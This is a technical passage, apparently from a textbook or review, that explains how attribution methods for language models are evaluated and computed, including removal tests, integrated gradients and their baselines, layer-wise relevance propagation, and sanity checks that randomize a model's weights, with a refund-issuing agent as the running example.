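An older solution was to train a model on the altered inputs so that they were no longer unfamiliar to it. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for image classifiers in 2019 and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They removed the supposedly important pixels from the whole dataset and trained a new model on the result. If the new model did worse than one trained after random removals, the pixels must have carried useful information.

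Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted this to text and addressed the problem of redundant words. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a method might rank "great" highest. Once "great" is removed, the new model can learn to use "liked" instead, so its accuracy stays high and the method looks wrong. They therefore recomputed the scores after each round of removal. A faithful method should pick out "liked" in the next round.

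Madsen and colleagues tested attention, two simple gradient methods and integrated gradients on eight datasets, using an older recurrent network and RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019. They tested attention only with the recurrent network. Their measure of faithfulness is 0% for a method no better than random and negative for a worse one. No method was consistently the most faithful. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored −14% with the recurrent network and 57% with RoBERTa. On the hardest of three synthetic reasoning tasks, integrated gradients scored −28% with RoBERTa, while the plain gradient scored 34%. Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and that anyone who wants to use a method has to measure its faithfulness on their own model and task.

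Retraining can't show why a particular agent issued a particular refund, because every removal produces a new model. The test instead evaluates an architecture and a dataset, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. Removing words can also leak the answer. If the method always removes "bad" from negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" must be positive, and the new model can learn that. Hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large language model for every round, either. Later work has mostly kept the model fixed and tried to control for the damage that removal does.

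### Comparing an explanation with random tokens

ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, made two measures standard. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score for its original prediction falls when we remove the tokens an explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is how much of that score remains when we keep only those tokens. An explanation that lists only the memory gets a perfect result for sufficiency and zero for comprehensiveness in the OR model, and the reverse in the AND model.

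Both measures have a weakness, because removing almost any large group of words will damage a prediction. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) therefore compare each explanation with random sets of tokens of the same size. They keep the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest, alter the rest, and record how much of the original prediction remains. Then they do the same for 50 random sets. The method's win rate is the proportion of random sets it beats, so chance would give 50%.

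Basu and Chakraborty run the whole test twice, each time with a different removal operator, or rule for altering the text outside the explanation. One operator deletes those tokens. The other, retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that would give away the answer. In their example, the review is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", and attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", and the explanation beats 92% of the random token sets. Infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", and the figure falls to 68%. Infill keeps the text at a roughly normal length but doesn't make it fluent.

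Basu and Chakraborty ran these tests on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. In 5 of the 28 model-dataset combinations, switching between deletion and infill moved attention's win rate across 55%, their threshold for positive evidence. The gap was largest for Llama 3.2 on a sentence-inference task, where attention beat 86% of random sets under deletion and 43% under infill. On the same task, Qwen 2.5 scored 77% with both. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts. On long film reviews, infill gave higher rates for most models, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of the text leaves very little to read.

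Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these "anti-faithful", though half of them had win rates between 45% and 50%, which means their explanations were about as good as random ones. Gradients did clearly worse than random for GPT-2 on the inference task, with a win rate of 30%. Basu and Chakraborty also found that gradients often gave high scores to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a".

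Neither attention nor gradients was better in every test. Under deletion, attention beat gradients for all seven models on short film reviews, and the gap was smaller on long ones. For Llama 3.2 on the inference task, attention was slightly ahead under deletion, but gradients scored 83% under infill, nearly twice as much as attention. In Arabic, Mistral's attention scores won 73% of comparisons and its gradients won 40%. In French, LFM2's gradients did better than its attention scores, by 73% to 60%.

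The results for other languages need more caution than the English ones. GPT-2's attention scores had a win rate of 16% on French reviews but 38% on English reviews translated into French, so much of the difference comes from the datasets. A separate check in the same paper varied how many tokens the explanation could keep, and at the original setting of 20% it found a win rate of 49% for GPT-2 on French. Rewording the prompt lowered the win rate of GPT-2's attention scores on short English reviews from 73% to 43%. These swings support the main finding that measured faithfulness depends on the test used, but they also make any single figure hard to rely on.

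Basu and Chakraborty also applied both approaches to the written reasoning steps of ten larger models. Their test and ERASER's comprehensiveness measure produced different verdicts in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those cases the favourable verdict came from ERASER's measure. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the comprehensiveness score was 0.86, but the explanation did better than only 20% of random sets. Researchers choose the thresholds for a favourable verdict, but a score of 0.86 means little if most random sets do better.

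### When the model already knows

Some influences on an action aren't in the context. Suppose the shop's policy offers refunds for late parcels, and the model also learned in training that shops usually give them. Deleting the policy may not change the action, because what the model learned can be enough to produce the refund. This is like the OR model, except that one of the two causes is in the AI's weights, so an investigator can't delete it by editing the prompt.

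In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this with three open models and 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. They trained a second version of each model on a set of documents. For each question, they built a context from six passages, three based on those documents and three based on documents not used in that training. They applied four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to both versions of each model.

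The extra training changed the order in which the passages ranked. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. For the three methods that score passages by the probability of the response, the scores also shifted lower. Trinh and colleagues then tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

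Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful here, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has learned its content. That standard fits a measure of relevance, but removing a passage tests whether it was necessary. If the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a score near zero is correct. It is a mistake to read that score as "irrelevant" and throw away a document that a human would need to check the answer. The result on telling sources apart is also weaker than it sounds, because the labels record where a passage came from, and a passage the model had never seen before would be labeled as evidence from the context even if the model ignored it.

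Replacing the cue can help when deleting it isn't enough. We could rewrite the policy to forbid refunds for late parcels and rerun the agent. If the agent then refuses the refund, we know that it reads the policy and that the policy can override what the model learned in training. That wouldn't show that the agent needed the original policy, which agreed with its training. If the agent still issues the refund, the policy probably has little control over this action.

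### Grading removal by removal

Despite these problems, researchers still usually judge attribution scores by removing cues. Removal changes the actual model's input and observes its output, so it doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the model. It works for scores from any source, including attention weights and gradients, because they all rank the cues and researchers can delete the top ones. Removal is also often close to the decision an operator faces. If the operator clears the memory, the agent will run on the shortened context, however unusual it looks.

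Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attribution methods in two ways. First, they delete the few highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the log-probability of the response falls. Second, they delete random subsets of sentences, add up the scores of the sentences that remain, and check whether these totals rank the subsets in the same order as the actual probabilities of the response. They call this rank correlation the linear datamodeling score.

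Each test favours methods that use a procedure similar to its own. No method can beat leave-one-out on the first test when only one sentence is deleted, because leave-one-out has already tried every single deletion and given the highest score to the one with the largest effect. ContextCite fits its weights to random deletions, which is nearly what the second test measures. Trinh and colleagues found this pattern with Qwen3 8B on questions about Wikipedia articles. Deleting the source ranked first by AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, caused a fall of 100, compared with 62 for ContextCite. On the second test, ContextCite came first with 0.96, and TokenShapley, which computes its scores from the model's internal representations, came last with 0.56.

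When Trinh and colleagues instead measured whether the model still chose the right answer on their cybersecurity questions, a method called TracLLM did best in seven of nine settings. This test uses a different target score but still removes or isolates the top passages. It has a further drawback for auditing, because it gives higher scores to methods that find passages that help the model answer correctly, while someone investigating a mistaken refund needs to find what caused the mistake.

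The circularity isn't a problem if the claim is about removal. Leave-one-out measures, by definition, what happens when one sentence is removed, so it makes sense to judge attention on that question by how closely it matches leave-one-out. The second test is also informative if it uses subsets that the method hasn't seen, since a linear model could fail to predict their outcomes. But doing well on either test doesn't show that a method has identified how the model reached its decision. A linear fit gives weights of 0.5 for both the OR and AND models, and its predictions have a rank correlation of about 0.82 with the true outcomes in each case, so the weights score equally well on both models even though they can't distinguish them.

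A harder test would be to compute the scores with one removal operator and check their predictions with another. For instance, if the memory's score came from deletion, it should also predict what the agent does when an ordinary log about opening hours replaces the memory. Basu and Chakraborty recommend at least reporting results under two operators, alongside random baselines, and treating any gap between the two sets of results as uncertainty about the explanation.

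## Gradients, integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Leave-one-out needs a separate run for every token, whereas a gradient method scores all the tokens with one forward pass and one backward pass. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed an example on a single graphics card. The forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds.

Let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the numbers in a token's embedding. The gradient of the target score *F* is another list of *n* numbers. Each one is the rate at which *F* changes when one number in the embedding changes and the others stay the same. For a very small change δ to the embedding:

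$$F(x+\delta) \approx F(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}$$

Investigators usually want one score per token, so they have to condense this list. The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squared rates. It measures the largest change in *F* that a tiny step of a given length in any direction could cause. It is never negative, so we can't use it to tell whether a token encouraged or discouraged the refund. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its rate and adds up the results. This estimates how much *F* would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the rates stayed constant on the way.

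Suppose a token has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.4). Its gradient norm is 0.5, and its gradient times input is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Another token with the same gradient but the embedding (1, −2) has the same gradient norm, but its gradient times input is −0.5.

Both scores describe the effect of very small changes, but removing a sentence is a large one. A model with 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary has only 100,000 token embeddings, so even swapping "refund" for the most similar token means jumping from one point to another. Deleting a sentence removes dozens of embeddings at once and shifts the position of all the later text. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the gradient as a local approximation. The gradient predicts the effect of a removal only if the target score changes at a nearly constant rate between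 the original input and the input without the sentence.

### Saturation

The toy models' formulas also work for cue values between 0 and 1, so we can differentiate them. In the OR model, *m* + *d* − *md*, the gradient is 1 − *d* for the memory and 1 − *m* for the definition of success. With both cues present, both gradients are 0. In the AND model, *md*, the gradients are *d* and *m*, so both are 1. These equal the leave-one-out scores because each formula is linear in each cue. The gradient therefore misses both causes in the OR model, as leave-one-out does.

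Gradients can also miss a cause that removal would find. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, which is called saturation. At *x* = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, although setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

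An agent's probabilities saturate in the same way. In the earlier example, each cue added 6 to the refund's logit minus the lookup's. With both cues present, the refund is nearly certain, and the gradient of its probability with respect to the memory is only about 0.0007. Removing the memory lowers the probability by about 0.05, over 60 times as much. If we use the logit difference as the target score, the gradient and the removal score are both 6. This avoids saturation in the softmax, but not in the model's layers.

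### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution was to measure the gradient at many points between a baseline and the real input, so that a flat stretch at the end doesn't hide a rise before it. Let *x* now stand for all the embeddings in the real input, and *x*′ for those in the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule, the target score changes along this line at the rate

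$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

The total change between the two ends is the integral of this rate. Since the rate is a sum with one term for each number *x*ᵢ, we can integrate each term separately and treat the result as that number's score:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

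A token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding, and a cue's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. In the ReLU example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 between the baseline and the input gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

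The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called the completeness axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by such axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated errors in the attribution from faults in the model or damage from altering the input. They show that integrated gradients also satisfy the following axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
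|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score |
| Dummy | A feature that the function doesn't depend on gets a score of zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values in the input, and equal values in the baseline, get equal scores |

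Other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy most of these axioms, but the straight line is the only single path that always satisfies symmetry. Averages over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms, and Shapley values are one such average. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the inputs are (1, 3), integrated gradients give the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, while Shapley values give each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

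Implementations usually can't compute the integral exactly, so they average the gradient at *K* evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total and using more steps if they don't.

### The toy models from two baselines

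The path from the baseline (0, 0), where both cues are absent, to (1, 1) runs through the points (α, α). In the AND model, the memory's gradient at each point is α, which averages ½ along the path. In the OR model, the gradient is 1 − α, which also averages ½. By symmetry, the definition gets ½ in both models too. The two models therefore get identical scores, although removing the memory stops the refund in the AND model and has no effect in the OR model.

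With the baseline (0, 1), only the memory is absent. The path runs through (α, 1), so *d* stays at 1. The memory's gradient is always 1 in the AND model and always 0 in the OR model, so its scores are 1 and 0 respectively. The definition scores 0 in both models because it doesn't change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the AND model in the same way and points out that the two sets of scores reflect different comparisons.

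| Baseline (*m*, *d*) | OR: memory, definition | AND: memory, definition |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Each baseline therefore corresponds to a different counterfactual question. Scores computed from the baseline (0, 0) show how the joint effect of the two cues is divided between them, and scores computed from (0, 1) show what the memory adds when the definition is already there. An operator who wants to know whether clearing the memory would have stopped the refund needs the second baseline. The completeness axiom doesn't help with this choice, because the scores in every row add up to the correct difference for their baseline.

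When the baseline differs from the input in only one cue, completeness means that the cue's score equals the effect of replacing it. Running the model once on the input and once on the baseline would give the same number, so the gradients are useful only for dividing that effect among the cue's tokens.

The toy models also show how the number of steps affects the scores. With the baseline (0, 0), 20 steps and the gradient taken at the end of each step, each cue scores 0.525 in the AND model and 0.475 in the OR model, so the totals are 1.05 and 0.95 instead of 1. With a single step, the method uses only the gradient at the real input, which is equivalent to gradient times input when the baseline is zero. Each cue then scores 1 in the AND model and 0 in the OR model.

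### What stands for the absence of text

Unlike a toy cue, a word has no obvious value for "absent". Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for images, which is a valid input. For text they used an all-zero embedding, which they acknowledged is not a valid input. They argued that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a word's embedding approaches zero as its importance does. This depends on how a particular model learned its embeddings and may not hold for every model.

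*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) still uses a baseline of zero embeddings. It applies integrated gradients with 50 steps to two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models to find the words that make a model treat a prompt as a test. It sets the gradients of the surrounding instructions to zero so that only the words of the test item receive scores, which leaves out any attribution that belongs to the instructions. The words it finds go into a dictionary for editing prompts. This is a reasonable way to use such scores, since rerunning the model on an edited prompt can show whether the words matter.

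Another option is the padding token, which fills out shorter texts so that texts of different lengths can be processed together. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the model never learns a meaning for this token, so its embedding could lie close to some words and far from others. He prefers the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to treat as a blank to fill in. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also uses the mask token as the baseline, for a language model trained to fill in masked tokens, and argues that the model has learned to treat it as a sign for "no information at this position". Most of today's agents use autoregressive models, which write one token after another and have no mask token.

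Even a trained mask does not fully represent absence, because it indicates that a word is there and that the context may help to guess it. If the shop's refund rule appears twice and we mask one copy, the model may fill in the blank from the other. A token for unknown words has a similar problem, because it indicates that an unfamiliar word is there.

A fourth option is the average of all the embeddings. It lies somewhere in the middle of the vocabulary, but no word has that embedding, and Sarpong and Commey warn that an average can be a highly unusual input. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists zero, mask, padding and average baselines for the language model RoBERTa. All four keep the tokens that mark the start and end of the text, so those tokens score zero. For an agent, we could similarly keep the system prompt and list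 of tools in the baseline.

Finally, the baseline can be another real prompt. To test the shop's memory, we could replace the log of the refunded customer with one about opening hours and leave everything else unchanged. This comparison comes closest to a question the operator might ask, and both ends of the path are real text. But the two logs must have the same number of tokens, since the method subtracts one list of embeddings from the other. The scores of individual tokens also depend on which words occupy the same positions in the two logs.

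| Baseline | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Zero embedding | Unimportant words have embeddings near zero |
| Padding token | An untrained embedding is neutral |
| Mask or unknown token | The model treats a blank or unfamiliar word as no information |
| Average embedding | The middle of the vocabulary is neutral |
| Contrasting prompt | The replacement text is the right comparison |

Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, so that we can read the attributions as shares of the output. They had in mind outputs between 0 and 1, and the advice doesn't carry over to log-probabilities, where zero means that the action is certain. Zero is at least a meaningful starting point when the target score is the refund's logit minus the lookup's, because it means that the two actions are equally likely.

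Many researchers don't choose a baseline. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses a software library's default baseline for integrated gradients. For a related method, it replaces every token with token 0, which is just the first entry in the model's vocabulary.

### Points on the path that no text can reach

Integrated gradients computes its scores from gradients at points along the path from the baseline to the input. Even when both ends are real text, every changed token in between is a blend of two embeddings, which the model never received in training.

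A variation on the OR model, with target score *m* + (1 − *m*)²*d*, shows how much this can matter. The score is 1 when either or both cues are present and 0 when neither is, so the model matches the OR model in all four possible contexts. But from the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients now gives the memory ⅔ and the definition ⅓. The difference comes entirely from values such as *m* = 0.5, which no real context contains. Leave-one-out and Shapley values depend only on the four real contexts, so they are the same for both versions.

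Sanyal and Ren tried to solve this in 2021 with discretized integrated gradients, which moves the path through the embeddings of real words. Enguehard compared it with ordinary integrated gradients on three small classifiers from the BERT family and three datasets of film reviews. One of his measures was how far the log-odds of the model's prediction fell when he masked the 20% of words with the highest scores. On this measure, which method did better depended on the baseline. The path through real words did better in eight of the nine settings when the baseline was the padding token, but worse in all nine when it was the mask token.

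### Sequential Integrated Gradients

Enguehard thought the main problem was that all the words change together, so the blended sentence may have a different meaning or none. His method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, changes one word at a time. The baseline for scoring each word is the original sentence with only that word masked.

The table gives comprehensiveness scores for BERT, with the highest-scoring 20% of words masked.

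| Dataset | Original, padding | Original, mask | Sequential, padding | Sequential, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (short film reviews) | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.201 | 0.307 | 0.360 | 0.390 |

Switching the baseline from padding to the mask improved the original method's results in all nine settings. The sequential method depended less on the baseline, and with the mask it beat the original in seven of the nine settings. However, the tests also mask words, which may favour scores that use a mask baseline.

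Using more integration steps made little difference to faithfulness. For BERT on the short reviews, increasing the number of steps from 50 to 250 reduced the completeness error from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. A small completeness error therefore shows that the integral was computed accurately, but doesn't show that the scores are faithful.

The sequential method is in effect a leave-one-out test with a mask. Its baseline for each word differs from the sentence only in that word, so by completeness the word's score, before Enguehard rescales it, equals the effect of masking that word alone. For a 25-word sentence, 26 ordinary model runs would give the same unscaled scores as 1,250 gradient calculations (50 steps per word). Enguehard's calculations for BERT took about five days on 2,000 of the long reviews. The method avoids strange blended sentences,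 but like other leave-one-out tests, it can miss a word's influence when other words are enough to produce the same output.

### Results on generative models

The classifiers in Enguehard's tests are much smaller than the models behind agents, and they choose between two labels. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues tested gradient methods on six generative models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were predicting the last word of a passage whose clues are spread across many sentences and translating German into English. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. The table gives the average fall for four of the models on the last-word task, where a larger fall means a better method.

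| Model | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.78 |

Integrated gradients used 20 points on the path and so took about 20 times as much computation as the other two. Across both tasks, they did clearly worse than gradient times input in six of the twelve settings and about equally well in five. In the remaining one, translation with Gemma 3 4B, they were the best of all the methods. But in Enguehard's tests on classifiers, integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness than gradient times input in every setting.

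Twenty steps may have been too few. Most current models rescale the numbers at each position before every layer, so even a heavily shrunken embedding can strongly affect the first layer. Much of the change in the target score may then happen very close to the zero baseline, where 20 evenly spaced points would miss it. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues suggest another explanation for the Gemma result, that methods may suit some architectures better than others. Gemma 3 alternates between attention layers that cover only nearby text and layers that cover the whole context.

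They also propose two methods of their own, and in ten of the twelve settings one of these significantly beat the best older method. Both use a gradient norm, computed for the model's whole distribution of next words or its overall confidence rather than for the score of one word. This is useful when no single word is correct, but it can't explain why the agent chose a refund over a lookup, because the calculation doesn't single out either action.

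*GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to find influential tokens and then steers a model's behaviour, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, both in language models and in models that also process images. However, Basu and Chakraborty report that most of the settings in which explanations did worse than chance involved gradient scores. These results do not establish a general ranking of methods, which is consistent with what Madsen and colleagues found on older models.

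### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Some researchers have looked for a replacement that needs only one backward pass and no path. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score, called "relevance", back through the network one layer at a time. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the relevance in each layer must add up to the output score. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit computes 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 4, its output is 10, and a relevance of 10 splits into 6 for *a* and 4 for *b*.

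LRP is closely related to gradients. Wang and colleagues note that a common version equals gradient times input, apart from a scaling factor and a small term for numerical stability. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) also computes a version for transformers as input times gradient, but with altered gradient rules for some operations. LRP software is also becoming easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a system with rules for all but one of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Llama 3.2 1B. This shows that LRP can run on such models, but not that its scores are correct.

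Multiplication is harder to handle than addition. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. AttnLRP, a recent version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), splits relevance equally between two numbers that the model multiplies. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 gets 12 and the intermediate product gets 12, which is then split into 6 each for the 2 and the 3. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each. The scores therefore depend on the order of multiplication, even though the product is the same. In both networks, setting any of the three numbers to zero lowers the output by 24, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give each number 8.

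LRP's scores can change with the order of multiplication, which breaks implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes this invariance as a requirement to ignore every aspect of how a model is built. The requirement is clearly right for claims about what would happen if we removed a cue, but it is also a limitation for claims about how the model reached its decision. Two networks can reach the outputs in the OR table in different ways, and if they give the same output for every input, integrated gradients must give them the same scores. LRP could in principle tell them apart, but it may also report differences that don't matter, such as a change in the order of multiplication.

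You et al. then measured how well several methods matched leave-one-out on BERT, masking one token at a time in film reviews. The methods included CP-LRP, a version of LRP that treats the attention weights as fixed and passes relevance only through the information that attention carries. They measured agreement by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews |
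|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Integrated gradients with an all-absent baseline measure something different from leave-one-out, so we shouldn't expect the two to agree perfectly. But if the words' effects added up, the two would match whenever they used the same stand-in for a missing word. A correlation of about zero means the integrated gradients scores are almost no use for predicting the effect of masking single words in these reviews.

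Which version of LRP does better depends on the test. On the short reviews, CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out. When You and colleagues deleted many words in order, AttnLRP was slightly better at separating important from unimportant words, scoring 0.83 against 0.79 for CP-LRP and 0.78 for leave-one-out. Because You and colleagues used only BERT and a small artificial network, the figures may not hold for large generative models.

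### Fixing the baseline or averaging over several

Dependence on the baseline isn't necessarily a defect, since the results of removal tests also depend on what replaces the missing cue. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that two conflicting scores can each be valid relative to its own baseline. Once we state the target score, the baseline and the path, integrated gradients have one correct value, and anyone with access to the model can recompute it. On this view, it is a mistake to publish a score of ½ for the memory without stating the baseline.

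The defence works best when the baseline is a real context that someone has a reason to ask about. An operator might ask how a run differs from one with an ordinary log in the memory, but has no reason to ask how it differs from one in which every embedding is zero, even though that question is just as precise.

If no single baseline stands out, we can average the scores over several. Expected gradients does this with baselines drawn at random from real data. Using *M* baselines with *K* steps each takes *M* × *K* gradient calculations, so 20 baselines with 50 steps each take 1,000. We can use fewer by drawing a random baseline and a random point on its path each time, but the estimate is then noisier. For text, the baselines must match the input in length.

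Averaging doesn't remove the choice of baseline either, because someone still has to decide which baselines to include and how often. The average also mixes scores for different comparisons. If we average the memory's scores from the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 1), the memory gets ¼ in the OR model and ¾ in the AND model. The two models now look different, but the memory would also get ¼ in a third model, where it always adds ¼ whether or not the definition is present. Removing the memory from the full context would lower the target score in the third model but have no effect in the OR model. The separate scores distinguish these two models, since the memory gets ½ and 0 in the OR model but ¼ from both baselines in the third.

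## Whether the scores carry information about the model

Reproducible attribution scores may still depend far more on the text than on the model. Suppose a method gives a shop's refund policy the highest score because the word "refund" appears in it often. The method would give the same score for an agent that ignored the policy.

### Randomizing the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether attribution scores depend on what a model has learned. The first replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. The second shuffles the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7, and trains a new model of the same design on them. In each test, the investigator then recomputes the scores for the same input. If they hardly change, they can't depend on what the model learned, so they are unsuitable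 for finding faults in it.

A model that computes 3*a* + 2*b* has the gradient (3, 2), so replacing its weights with random ones changes its gradient too. An edge detector, which marks the sharp outlines in a picture, would fail both checks because it doesn't use a model. Its output still looks much like some published explanations, since the outlines often belong to the object the model identifies. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people can easily mistake such a picture for an explanation.

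They randomized the weights one layer or block at a time, starting from the output layer, until no learned weights remained. In a separate run, they randomized a single layer and left the rest unchanged. The largest model was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the photographs in ImageNet. The others were small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). For the test with shuffled labels, they trained the small networks until they got more than 95% of the training labels right. A network can only learn shuffled labels by memorizing them, and these networks did no better than chance on new images.

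They compared two sets of scores by correlating the pixels' ranks, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. They also used two measures of visual similarity. One of these, SSIM (the structural similarity index), compares the brightness and contrast of small patches.

| Method | How it works | After randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change for each pixel | Scores changed |
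| Grad-CAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's outputs, weighted by their gradients | Scores changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | A gradient that drops negative values at every ReLU | Scores stayed almost the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation | Scores stayed almost the same |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Multiply gradients by the input or its distance from a baseline | Pictures looked similar, but signs changed |

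In the last row, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The two methods therefore still marked the same pixels, but whether they scored a pixel as counting for or against the label was now unrelated to its original sign. The test with shuffled labels gave similar results.

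Multiplying the gradient by the input explains this. A black pixel has a value of zero, so the product is zero whatever the gradient. The black background of an MNIST digit therefore scores zero in any network, and the digit stands out even if the network has learned nothing.

Text has a milder version of the same problem, because some token embeddings are longer than others. Suppose the gradient for a token consists of independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Its dot product with the token's embedding *x* is then a score with standard deviation σ‖*x*‖, where ‖*x*‖ is the embedding's length. A token whose embedding is twice as long typically gets a score of twice the magnitude, even though the gradient contains no information. The gradient norm doesn't have this problem, since it leaves out the embedding.

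### When unchanged scores are correct

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a faithful method could also give similar scores for a trained network and a random one. An MNIST image, for example, contains only a digit, so the trained network should rely on the digit, and the random network's filters will respond to it too. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers test.

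They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on something that a random network would not single out. In the first, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST images, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In the second task, they put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the item from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one.

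So Guided Backpropagation, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' check, passed it on the redesigned tasks. Yona and Greenfeld support this with example pictures rather than similarity scores, so it is evidence that the method can reflect the model, but not a measure of how reliably it does. On ordinary images, the method still gives nearly the same picture for a network that has learned the task and one that hasn't, so we can't tell from the picture which network we have. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the check may be too weak to choose between methods, because plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both pass it on the redesigned tasks.

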